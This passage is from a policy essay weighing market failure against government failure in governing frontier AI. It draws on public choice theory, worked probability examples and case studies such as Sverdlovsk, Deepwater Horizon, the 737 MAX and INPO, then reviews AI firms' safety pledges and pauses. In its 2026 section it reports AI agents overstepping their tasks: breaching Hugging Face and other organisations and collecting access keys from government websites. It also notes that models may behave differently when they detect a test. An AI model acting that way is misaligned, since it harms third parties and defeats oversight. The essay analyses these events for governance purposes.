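The law professor Neil Komesar proposed another method in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He compared markets, politics and courts by asking who takes part in each, which depends on what people stand to gain and how much money and effort it takes to participate. An institution tends to serve people badly if taking part isn't worth the money and effort to them.

One of his cases was a 1970 lawsuit in New York over a cement plant whose dust and vibration damaged nearby homes. A few neighbours with large losses can bargain with a plant, sue it or lobby a politician. If the same damage is spread over thousands of people, each has little reason to do any of these. The conditions that make a market fail can therefore make courts and legislatures fail too.

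Frontier AI is an extreme case. In the earlier invented examples, a selfish member of the public would gain a few dollars at most by paying a firm to hold back, supporting a testing rule or casting an informed vote. This small individual gain keeps the public from bargaining with AI firms, and it is also a reason to expect weak regulation. Anyone who argues for political control because the public is weak in the market has to explain why the public would be stronger in politics.

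One possible explanation is that the three institutions don't all get worse at the same rate. A few donors can pay for a campaign that benefits everyone, but no small group can consent to a risk on behalf of 8 billion people. Another is that in politics, a majority with little at stake can outvote a minority with a great deal at stake, a problem markets mostly lack. Voters who dislike data centres might support a ban on a useful medical system without thinking much about the patients who need it.

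Courts are more open to a single person who has suffered a large loss, but they usually act after the harm, which is too late for many catastrophes. Komesar's method doesn't produce a number, and people can still disagree about which institution would serve the public least badly. McGinnis and Stippich (2024), who cite Komesar, apply the concept of the nirvana fallacy to antitrust law and argue that a market that is far from perfect may still be better than the available remedies.

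### Zhang's challenge to AI policy

In *Nirvana AI Governance*, the legal scholar Zhang (2025) finds Demsetz's fallacies in proposals to regulate AI. Zhang thinks people who recommend licences or audits often show that AI companies pursue profit, then assume a government would do better. They don't explain how officials would overcome their lack of technical expertise, poor information or slowness to respond.

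He illustrates the free lunch fallacy with a set of Chinese rules for generative AI issued in 2023. He reads one article as a zero-risk standard because it prohibits a long list of outputs. Companies can meet it only by making their chatbots refuse many harmless requests. He also objects to a proposed legal duty for language models to tell the truth, since people have never managed to avoid careless speech. He likewise opposes rules that demand fuller explanations from AI systems than anyone expects from human decision-makers.

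These are useful criticisms, but Zhang makes a claim about firms that needs the same scrutiny. He writes that AI companies under sufficient market forces will keep reducing their systems' risks "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". He supports this by citing a book about competition and his own earlier article about chatbots. The essay doesn't compare firms' records under competition and under a regulator, though he wants that kind of evidence from people who favour regulation.

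He does say that self-regulation works especially well when users can see an improvement and the public wants it. That fits a chatbot that invents legal cases, because a lawyer who catches it can switch to another chatbot, but not a small chance of an epidemic, which no customer can observe. The word "sufficient" also makes the claim hard to test, because if a firm increases its risks, anyone can say that competition must have been too weak.

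In the models of racing, adding competitors usually raised the risk of catastrophe. The models show that we can't assume competition makes firms safer, though they aren't evidence of what firms have done.

Zhang also recommends comparing AI with the real world, where people already live with many risks. This is sensible for bias or misinformation, which existed long before chatbots. Extinction is different because nobody has experience of recovering from it. Zhang says he is criticising the reasoning behind proposals, not their conclusions, so a licensing scheme could still be better than the status quo.

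### A worked comparison

Suppose unregulated firms would create a 2% chance of disaster, and an ideal regulator would lower it to 0.5%. A real regulator might work as well as the ideal one. Firms might also capture it, leaving the chance at 2%. Or officials might use their new powers to speed up a race with another country, raising the chance to 3%. The table shows the average chance of disaster under two sets of invented probabilities for these three outcomes.

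| What the regulator does | Chance of disaster | How likely, on an optimistic view | How likely, on a pessimistic view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 0.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Is captured and changes nothing | 2% | 40% | 30% |
| Speeds up a national race | 3% | 20% | 50% |
| **Average chance of disaster** | | **1.6%** | **2.2%** |

On the optimistic view, regulation lowers the risk from 2% to 1.6%, even though the regulator fails more often than it succeeds. On the pessimistic view, regulation raises the risk to 2.2%.

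If w is the probability that the regulator works and r is the probability that it speeds up a race, the average risk in percentage points is

2 − 1.5w + r

Regulation therefore lowers the risk whenever w is more than two-thirds of r. The probability of capture doesn't appear in the formula because a captured regulator in this example doesn't change the risk. Someone who thinks capture is very likely has good reason to doubt that a regulator is worth its cost, but needs a further argument to show that it would be dangerous. One such argument is that a captured regulator's approval might reassure people who would otherwise be careful.

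The cost of regulation can also change the answer. If a disaster would do $50 trillion of harm, the optimistic reduction of 0.4 percentage points is worth $200 billion, while an ideal regulator's reduction of 1.5 points is worth $750 billion. Suppose a regulator cost $300 billion, including the value of useful products it delayed. It would be worth the money if it performed ideally, but its cost would exceed its benefit if it achieved only the optimistic reduction.

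The 2% figure for firms also has to describe real firms, so it should account for careful leaders, reputations and employees who object, as well as for the race between firms. A critic who rejected a regulator with a 1.6% risk because a perfectly responsible firm would run only a 0.5% risk would commit the nirvana fallacy in favour of the market.

Nobody knows the true probabilities. Someone who finds the two views equally plausible should put the risk under regulation at 1.9%, only slightly lower than the risk without it. In that case, finding out which view is right, or designing a regulator that is less likely to join a race, could be more useful than arguing about whether to regulate.

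### When a mistake can't be undone

Markets and governments both correct many of their errors. Customers leave a firm that sells dangerous products, and voters can replace a government that handled a flood badly. Neither correction is possible after human extinction, so the comparison has to rest on how well each institution would do the first time.

Irreversible harm can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth $150 billion if it is safe, but does $1 trillion of permanent harm if it is dangerous. An immediate release has an average benefit of $135 billion and an average harm of $100 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $35 billion.

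But suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the system is dangerous, and would reduce the value of a safe system by $10 billion. Waiting is then worth $126 billion on average, because the developer releases the system only if it is safe. If the harm could be reversed, so that withdrawing a dangerous system limited the damage to $50 billion, releasing it immediately would be worth $130 billion on average, slightly more than waiting.

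Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this kind of argument in 1974 about building on land that nobody could later restore. The argument depends on learning something during the delay. If the year of testing revealed nothing and the developer then released the system, waiting would be worth only $26 billion, less than an immediate release.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, society gradually learns how dangerous a new technology is, but some industries that have adopted it may be unable to give it up. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and usually faster later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt it too quickly. A single rule for every industry helps but generally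 doesn't fully correct this.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue about what a good policy would be by comparing the market with the choices of a planner who cares about everyone, so a real government would still have to be compared with real firms. Their model also concerns the use of AI across industries, but a firm might lose control of a system before selling it.

Governments have their own difficulty with timing. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) describe the Collingridge dilemma in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. Early on, a government can still change a technology's course but doesn't know what effects the technology will have. Once the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is expensive. Carvão and colleagues also warn that detailed early rules may write mistaken assumptions into law.

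Too much control is usually the less harmful mistake when the alternative is extinction, but it can also cause irreversible harm. Patients may die waiting for a treatment that a delayed system might have found. A bad regulator may also be hard to remove, since Wolf found no reliable mechanism for closing public programmes that don't work.

The ability to undo a policy can matter as much as the policy itself. Suppose the legislature in the worked comparison could recognise that a regulator was speeding up a race and abolish it in time to bring the risk back to 2%. The average risk would then be 1.4% on the optimistic view and 1.7% on the pessimistic one, so regulation would now be better than none on either view. This assumes that the race would stop when the regulator closed, which is doubtful if a foreign government had already responded.

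Irreversibility therefore strengthens the case for whichever institution is less likely to cause the disaster, which isn't necessarily the government. On the pessimistic view, firms are still slightly less likely to cause it, and this small advantage matters more the worse the disaster would be.

### What would count as evidence?

The probabilities in the worked comparison are invented, but the past behaviour of firms and governments can make some values more plausible than others. Evidence that firms give up profits for safety would justify lowering the 2%, and evidence that governments act early and enforce their rules would justify raising the probability that a regulator works.

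An observation is useful only if it would be more likely under one theory than under its rival. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the government failure lens fits a particular government. She expects that government to sign a voluntary safety agreement with AI firms 90% of the time if the lens is right, and 85% of the time if it is wrong. Seeing such an agreement should raise her confidence only to 51%. She might give a well-funded, binding law passed before any accident a 10% chance if the lens is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. Seeing that law instead should lower her confidence from 50% to 17%.

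Firms' behavior is most informative when caution hurts their business. Almost any theory would predict that a firm tests for errors its customers dislike, but self-interest is a weaker explanation when a firm holds back a profitable model while a rival gains customers. It also matters when a firm becomes more cautious, because an accident or the threat of a new law gives even a selfish firm a reason to change.

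Voters' neglect of prevention can be expected to keep an AI safety agency small, while Niskanen's theory predicts that an established agency will grow too large. A big budget is therefore evidence against government failure only if it funds work that could reduce the risk.

Some observations fit both lenses, so they can't show which failure is greater. The table marks them "Both".

| Lens | What to check | What the lens predicts | What would count against it |
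|---|---|---|---|
| Market failure | Does a firm's restraint survive a rival's gain? | The firm drops a costly precaution when a rival takes its customers or its lead | The firm keeps the precaution and accepts the loss |
| Market failure | Does restraint come before or after an accident? | The firm takes costly precautions only after an accident has hurt its business | The firm takes them before any accident, with no new law in prospect |
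| Government failure | Does the government act before there is visible harm? | It waits until voters can see victims | It acts on test results or expert warnings |
| Government failure | Does it fund the action? | It announces a policy without the money to carry it out | It pays for enough skilled staff and computing power to check firms' claims |
| Government failure | Does the action bind? | Firms can ignore the rule at little cost | Officials enforce the rule even against a firm with political influence |
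| Both | Do firms and a government sign a voluntary agreement? | Yes, because it costs firms little and earns politicians credit | Decides nothing |
| Both | Does lobbying weaken a safety rule? | Yes, because firms avoid a cost and politicians keep an ally | Decides nothing |
| Both | Do several years pass without a catastrophe? | Probably, because even a badly managed risk may not materialise for years | Decides nothing |

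## What does the record of earlier dangerous technologies show?

Governments and firms have run dangerous technologies for decades, and their records show what each does when caution means giving something up. Most people know the famous cases because something went wrong, so these cases are better evidence of how institutions fail than of how often they fail.

### States that check their own work

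During the Cold War, the American armed forces held most of the risk from their nuclear weapons. They operated the weapons, enforced the safety rules, investigated accidents and largely decided what the public could know. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a hidden history of close calls.

He studied a January 1968 accident in which a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bomber had been watching the base's early-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, commanders could tell a fault from a Soviet attack. This backup created a new way for a war to start by accident, because if the bomber had crashed into the radar,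 commanders would have lost both at once and might have concluded that an attack had begun.

In the abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why such organisations can't be perfectly safe. Backups often share a hidden weakness, and in a tightly connected system one failure quickly causes others. Parochial interests also limit what the people involved learn from accidents. Public choice theorists would expect this, since an officer who reports a near-accident may be reporting his own mistake.

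Still, no accident has ever set off a nuclear explosion. That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the chance of such an accident had been 1% a year, there would have been a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet army biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documented 66 deaths. It placed nearly all of the victims that week in a strip about 4 km long, running downwind from the laboratory. Livestock died in villages up to 50 km away along the same line.

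Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He also said that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city, but that figure is probably too high. Meselson and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of the workers at a factory in the spores' path caught anthrax. Even if every city resident had breathed in as much as those workers, a 2% death rate would have meant 24,000 deaths.

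According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the army told nobody what had happened, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, and by the end of that day at least 21 of the 66 had died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the medical records. In 1988 Soviet doctors were still presenting the meat story in the United States, where some of Meselson's group found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

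The Soviet Union had a strong reason to hide the cause of the accident, because the weapons work violated an international agreement, as Brickley notes in *Matthew Meselson*. A company might also lie about an accident, but it can't send the secret police to collect the evidence. The same state built the weapons, inspected the laboratory and controlled the courts, so no one could make it stop the work or pay compensation. Public choice theory predicts this behaviour well, and market failure theory adds little because nothing was being sold.

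States can do better than this, even with their own weapons. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes how the US Navy made its submarines safer. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up a safety programme within 54 days, and it has not lost a submarine certified under the programme since.

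The Navy divided the work among three groups. Managers responsible for cost and schedule could choose only from designs that a separate technical authority had approved, and a third group enforced the safety rules. The Navy also had more reason to be careful than the Soviet laboratory did, because its own crews and very expensive ships were at risk, while most of the victims at Sverdlovsk were civilians.

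### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. BP ran the project, Transocean operated the rig and Halliburton cemented the well. The Oil Spill Commission found that people at the three companies had made a series of decisions that saved time and money, but had not fully appreciated the risks. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests.

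Much of the loss fell on fishermen and tourist businesses along the coast, so market failure theory predicts that an operator will take too little care. The law made this worse by capping liability for damages at $75 million unless the operator was grossly negligent or broke safety rules.

But BP was rich enough to pay for the disaster, which eventually cost it about $65 billion, so a company that had judged the risk correctly would have spent more on the well out of self-interest. BP had been using the wrong measures of safety. It reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that its managers measured and rewarded the prevention of ordinary workplace injuries, and gave much less attention to preventing explosions. An AI firm could make the same mistake if it judged its safety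 by how rarely its chatbot gave offensive answers.

The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling and also collected the government's revenue from offshore oil. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill said this gave the agency a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". The commission's co-chair, William Reilly, testified that the agency's budget had fallen by 20% since 1984 while offshore production had tripled (House Committee on Natural Resources, *Final Report of the President's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon*, 2011).

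The agency had no meaningful rules for cementing a well or testing the cement. It took many of its standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". For years the institute also resisted a rule requiring every operator to have a complete safety management system.

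This looks like regulatory capture combined with the neglect that public choice theorists expect before a disaster. It also let the companies' own errors go uncorrected. Reilly began the investigation believing BP was a rogue company, but he changed his mind because Transocean and Halliburton, which had also made serious mistakes, worked for oil companies around the world.

From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both, which suggests that regulation and local working practices made a large difference. But the figures are only weak evidence about blowouts, because most such deaths come from ordinary accidents, and BP's record shows that a company can prevent those without preventing explosions.

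Not all European governments acted in advance either. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, Britain required companies to make a detailed case for each installation's safety. The United States made safety management systems mandatory only after Deepwater Horizon. That rule specifies the processes companies must follow but sets no numerical goal for risk, according to the National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023).

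The commission also advised the industry to create a safety body independent of the American Petroleum Institute, but the body the industry set up in 2011 was part of the institute.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after its rival Airbus began winning large orders for a more fuel-efficient jet. Updating an old design was quicker than developing a new one, and airlines would save money if their pilots needed little retraining. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the pilots had to train in a simulator.

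Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down automatically, to make the plane handle like earlier 737s. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the plane, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted for the government while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing also made the software considerably more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know.

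In January 2011, the Oil Spill Commission praised this kind of delegation as a good example of industry and government sharing experts. The argument for it was reasonable, since the engineers who knew the most about the planes worked for Boeing and the government couldn't match their salaries. Safety also improved for years while the arrangement was in place. But it left the FAA dependent on what Boeing's employees told it, much as the legislature depends on its agency in Laffont and Tirole's model.

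After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the plane might have another 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came about three months after that analysis, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after many other countries had done so. This fits the theory that officials fear immediate complaints about a delay more than a disaster that may not happen.

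Competition with Airbus helps to explain why Boeing hurried, but fixing the software was still in Boeing's own interest. The crisis cost it more than $20 billion, far more than better software and simulator training would have. Its managers may have misjudged the danger, or cared more about their own careers than about the company. The chief executive lost his job but left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Either explanation is worrying for AI, because a firm may take too little care even when it would bear much of the loss itself.

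### Why did flying become so safe?

Despite the MAX, commercial aviation has one of the best safety records of any dangerous industry. The Oil Spill Commission reported that in the 1950s there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year, and only 20% of Americans were willing to fly. By 1991 there were ten to twenty times as many flights but only four or five accidents a year, so the accident rate per flight had fallen roughly 30-fold or more. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person.

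Boeing and the airlines had a strong commercial reason to improve safety, because most of the potential victims were also their customers. Crashes are widely reported, and frightened passengers can stop flying. Most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would not be customers of the company that developed the AI.

Governments also contributed. The FAA sets standards and can ground a plane, while a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can therefore criticise the FAA without criticising itself. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. This makes it easier for the industry to learn from close calls than it was for the military organisations Sagan studied.

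Aviation therefore mostly shows what markets and governments can do together when accidents are visible, common enough to learn from and small enough to survive. It is poor evidence that either works alone.

### Inspectors from rival companies

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Each had learned that another company's accident could ruin its business, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

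The Oil Spill Commission described how INPO worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people, many of them borrowed from other utilities, inspected every site every two years. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5, and once a year its president revealed the grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private meeting. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade during the meeting.

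The utilities also jointly owned an insurer that covered damage to their plants, and it charged higher premiums to sites with worse INPO grades. A company that left INPO would probably have lost this coverage.

Even so, INPO needed the government to back up its peer pressure. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators were sleeping on duty. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, but the reactors kept running until the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered them shut in 1987, more than two years after the first of these reports. INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Rees also thought INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's power.

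Self-policing has worked less well when government has done less to back it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger from falling house prices. Electric utilities had a voluntary plan, rather than federal rules, for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

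American reactors have become safer since the 1980s, with fewer emergency shutdowns and less radiation exposure. Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO also had some advantages that an AI equivalent would lack. Most utilities were regional monopolies, so one could show another how it ran a reactor without losing customers. The Oil Spill Commission doubted that oil companies would be as open, because they had trade secrets to protect and worried about antitrust law, concerns that AI firms share.

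### Who pays for a nuclear accident?

The insurer in the INPO scheme covered only the utilities' own property. Harm to the public is covered under the Price–Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to limit the nuclear industry's total liability for an accident. Reactor makers and utilities had refused to go ahead without such protection. A government study that year estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. The limit was $560 million, 8% of the estimated property damage alone, and most of it would have come from the government.

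Congress has since raised the limit and moved the cost to the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor. The insurance and contributions total about $16 billion. Beyond that, the companies owe nothing, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims. In 2024 Congress extended the law until 2065.

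In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster would come to about $70 billion. If an American nuclear accident did that much harm, the industry would not be liable for about $54 billion of it.

Each company's incentive is weaker still, because the others pay most of the bill. A company with one reactor that caused the $70 billion accident would contribute $158 million, less than a quarter of a cent for each dollar of harm. Price–Anderson therefore gives even a rich firm the weak incentives of a judgment-proof one, because the law caps what it must pay.

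The state chose to leave this part of the risk unpriced. Economists' estimates of what the limit is worth range from less than $1 million to more than $20 million a year per reactor. The law does let victims collect without proving negligence, and the shared bill gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety. Without the limit, utilities might also have built more coal plants, whose pollution kills people every year. But the limit left safety more dependent on regulators, INPO and the owners' fear of losing an expensive plant.

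Price–Anderson shows how the market and the government can both contribute to the same danger. Nuclear companies would have given too little weight to harm to strangers even without the law, and Congress let them ignore more of it by capping their liability. A similar cap for AI firms would remove liability's deterrent effect for some of the accidents they could pay for.

### Winston's review

A few disasters can't show which kind of failure is more common. In *Government Failure versus Market Failure* (2006), the economist Clifford Winston reviewed about 30 years of research on American policies meant to correct market failures. These included antitrust law, price regulation, consumer information, pollution control and public services.

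Winston concluded that government failure may have cost the United States considerably more than market failure. Some policies were aimed at problems that barely existed. Others addressed serious problems, such as pollution, but cost far more than necessary.

Winston's evidence is a good reason not to assume that an AI regulator would work well. But a policy that costs more than necessary can still be better than no policy, so the finding about waste doesn't show that the country would have been better off leaving pollution unregulated. The evidence is also weaker on catastrophic risk than on ordinary regulation, because researchers can measure a policy's effect on prices or air quality much more easily than its effect on a disaster that happens once a century or never.

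Airlines show why economic regulation and safety regulation need separate treatment. The federal government had been bad at controlling fares and routes but fairly good at regulating safety. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it ended the fare and route controls but kept the safety rules. Fares fell on average after inflation, and flying continued to get safer.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

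Comparisons between states and firms probably make states look safer than they are, because states can hide more. BP couldn't conceal a burning rig, but American intelligence analysts examined their 1979 satellite images of Sverdlovsk more closely only after newspapers reported the anthrax outbreak there, according to the National Security Archive. If the spores had drifted over empty fields, people outside the Soviet Union might never have learned of the accident. Firms also conceal close calls, and the American Petroleum Institute opposed changes to the rules on reporting incidents. But courts and regulators can usually obtain a firm's records more easily than an army's.

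These accidents were also small compared with a catastrophe. BP and Boeing survived, paid billions and could change how they worked. Their cases show that firms can be careless about harm they can afford to pay for, but not how a firm behaves when the possible harm is fifty times its value.

AI also changes faster than these technologies. An INPO team could return after two years and find the same reactor, while a leading AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period. Reactor operators might also behave better while an inspector is watching. With AI, the model itself might too, because some models can tell a test from real use, so an inspector may have to question the model's behavior as well as the operators'.

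## How have AI firms behaved since 2023?

AI firms started with promises that nobody had the job of checking, whereas American nuclear operators backed their promises to one another with inspections. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the weights from theft and share information about risks. Nine more companies signed up later.

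Both lenses predict that firms will sign such promises, so it is more revealing to see which ones the firms kept.

### Which promises did the firms keep?

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed list of actions based on the commitments, giving points for those that a company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six highest-scoring companies, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group.

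The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This promise matters a lot for catastrophic risk because anyone who stole the weights could strip out the safeguards. But the weights are also a firm's most valuable property, so even a selfish firm has a reason to guard them, and it has good reasons not to describe its security in public. The low scores may reflect secrecy more than carelessness. The researchers also blamed the White House for accepting vague wording and setting up no way to monitor what the companies did.

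At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Most of the large developers have published a framework, which cost them little, but keeping the promise to stop could be very expensive. In July 2026, expert reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

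Those reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it isn't a neutral sponsor. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the six subjects graded: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The reviewers relied on public documents and on information from the companies.

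In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), these scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use, because they also count factors such as governance and transparency.

The gap between a C+ and an F is hard to explain if every firm responds only to the same prize, so a firm's leaders and mission probably make some difference. But Fortune (2025) reported that all eight companies covered in the previous edition got a D or an F for existential safety. Of all kinds of safety, customers have the least reason to pay for preventing extinction, so market failure theory predicts the worst grades there.

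The 2026 reviewers also pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, and had gradually lifted the bans since 2024. Armed forces are large customers, so the bans had become more costly to keep.

### Who held back before an accident?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used on any earlier model, because its tests suggested the model might help novices build biological weapons.

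However, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the release broke a promise from 2023. Anthropic had promised that before training a model at this level of danger, it would define the next level and its warning signs. When it released the model, it had set general thresholds for the next level but no detailed warning signs. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had revised it in October 2024. Anthropic therefore kept the safeguards that let it sell the model, but did not keep a promise that might have delayed the release.

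Two months later OpenAI postponed the release of a downloadable model to run more safety tests. According to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, Altman explained that the company could never take the model back once it was out. On the same day a Chinese competitor, Moonshot, released a powerful downloadable model, yet OpenAI still waited until August. The simplest version of market failure theory doesn't predict this, because OpenAI held back alone, before any harm, while a rival moved ahead. But OpenAI was going to give the model away, so it lost little revenue by waiting a few weeks.

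In April 2026, Anthropic held back a more valuable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. It did this alone and before any publicly known accident, less than two months after withdrawing its pledge to pause.

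Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it cost the company to keep its best model from most customers. It could have been very expensive, because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Yet revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, when the restriction was in force. That is a rise from roughly $5 billion to $12 billion, calculated back from third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion.

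Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this to other causes, including a strong new model from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's other models. Anthropic might have earned even more by selling Mythos Preview to everyone. But if it was short of chips, it could use the chips it had to serve other customers, and the true cost of not selling the model to everyone would be small.

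By September Anthropic had built the restriction into its product line. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while only approved customers can use Mythos, whose safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A firm is more likely to keep a restriction that still lets it earn money from the model.

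Even so, customers had complained about the safeguards, price and data-retention rules of the first version of Fable. Anthropic presented the September version as a step towards addressing those complaints. A firm that receives such complaints does not hear from the third parties its safeguards protect.

OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint. From 26 June 2026, it let only a small group of government-vetted partners use the strongest version, Sol, and it released the model to everyone about two weeks later. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI needed no permission. But the government had forced Anthropic's newest models offline two weeks before the limited release, so OpenAI could see what might happen to a firm that didn't cooperate. OpenAI also made clear that it didn't want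 such vetting to become permanent.

### Who was harmed in the incidents of 2026?

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and gained access to some of its data and several accounts. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility a few days later, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had carried out most of the attack.

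At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three companies during tests (also mentioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so the public learned of them months late.

In September OpenAI disclosed that agents gathering data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. The agents had found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reported in October that Anthropic had disclosed unintended actions by Claude against outside organisations, including some government websites, and that the White House had then directed AI firms to secure their systems. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting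 off internet access for frontier model training* also names Google among the companies behind a series of reports of AI misbehaviour.

These break-ins were far smaller than a catastrophe, but they fit the theory of market failure. The harm fell on organisations that had no part in the tests. Customers couldn't punish OpenAI by refusing to buy the model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, because it had never been on sale.

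The victim was the first to disclose the Hugging Face attack, but the firms revealed much of the rest. OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A firm concerned only with its reputation might have kept quiet about actions nobody had noticed, but concealment had become riskier after July because a victim who later found traces of an attack would know whom to suspect.

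Other companies reacted by forming an industry body, as the American utilities did after Three Mile Island. Profile.ru describes an alliance of more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and SpaceX, that was formed at the suggestion of the chipmaker Nvidia and plans to write common safety standards for AI agents. Unlike the utilities' institute, the alliance began without inspectors.

### What did the firms pause?

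Most of the information about OpenAI's pauses comes from the company itself. The main ones concern Astra, which was to be its new flagship model, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for good results on tasks.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
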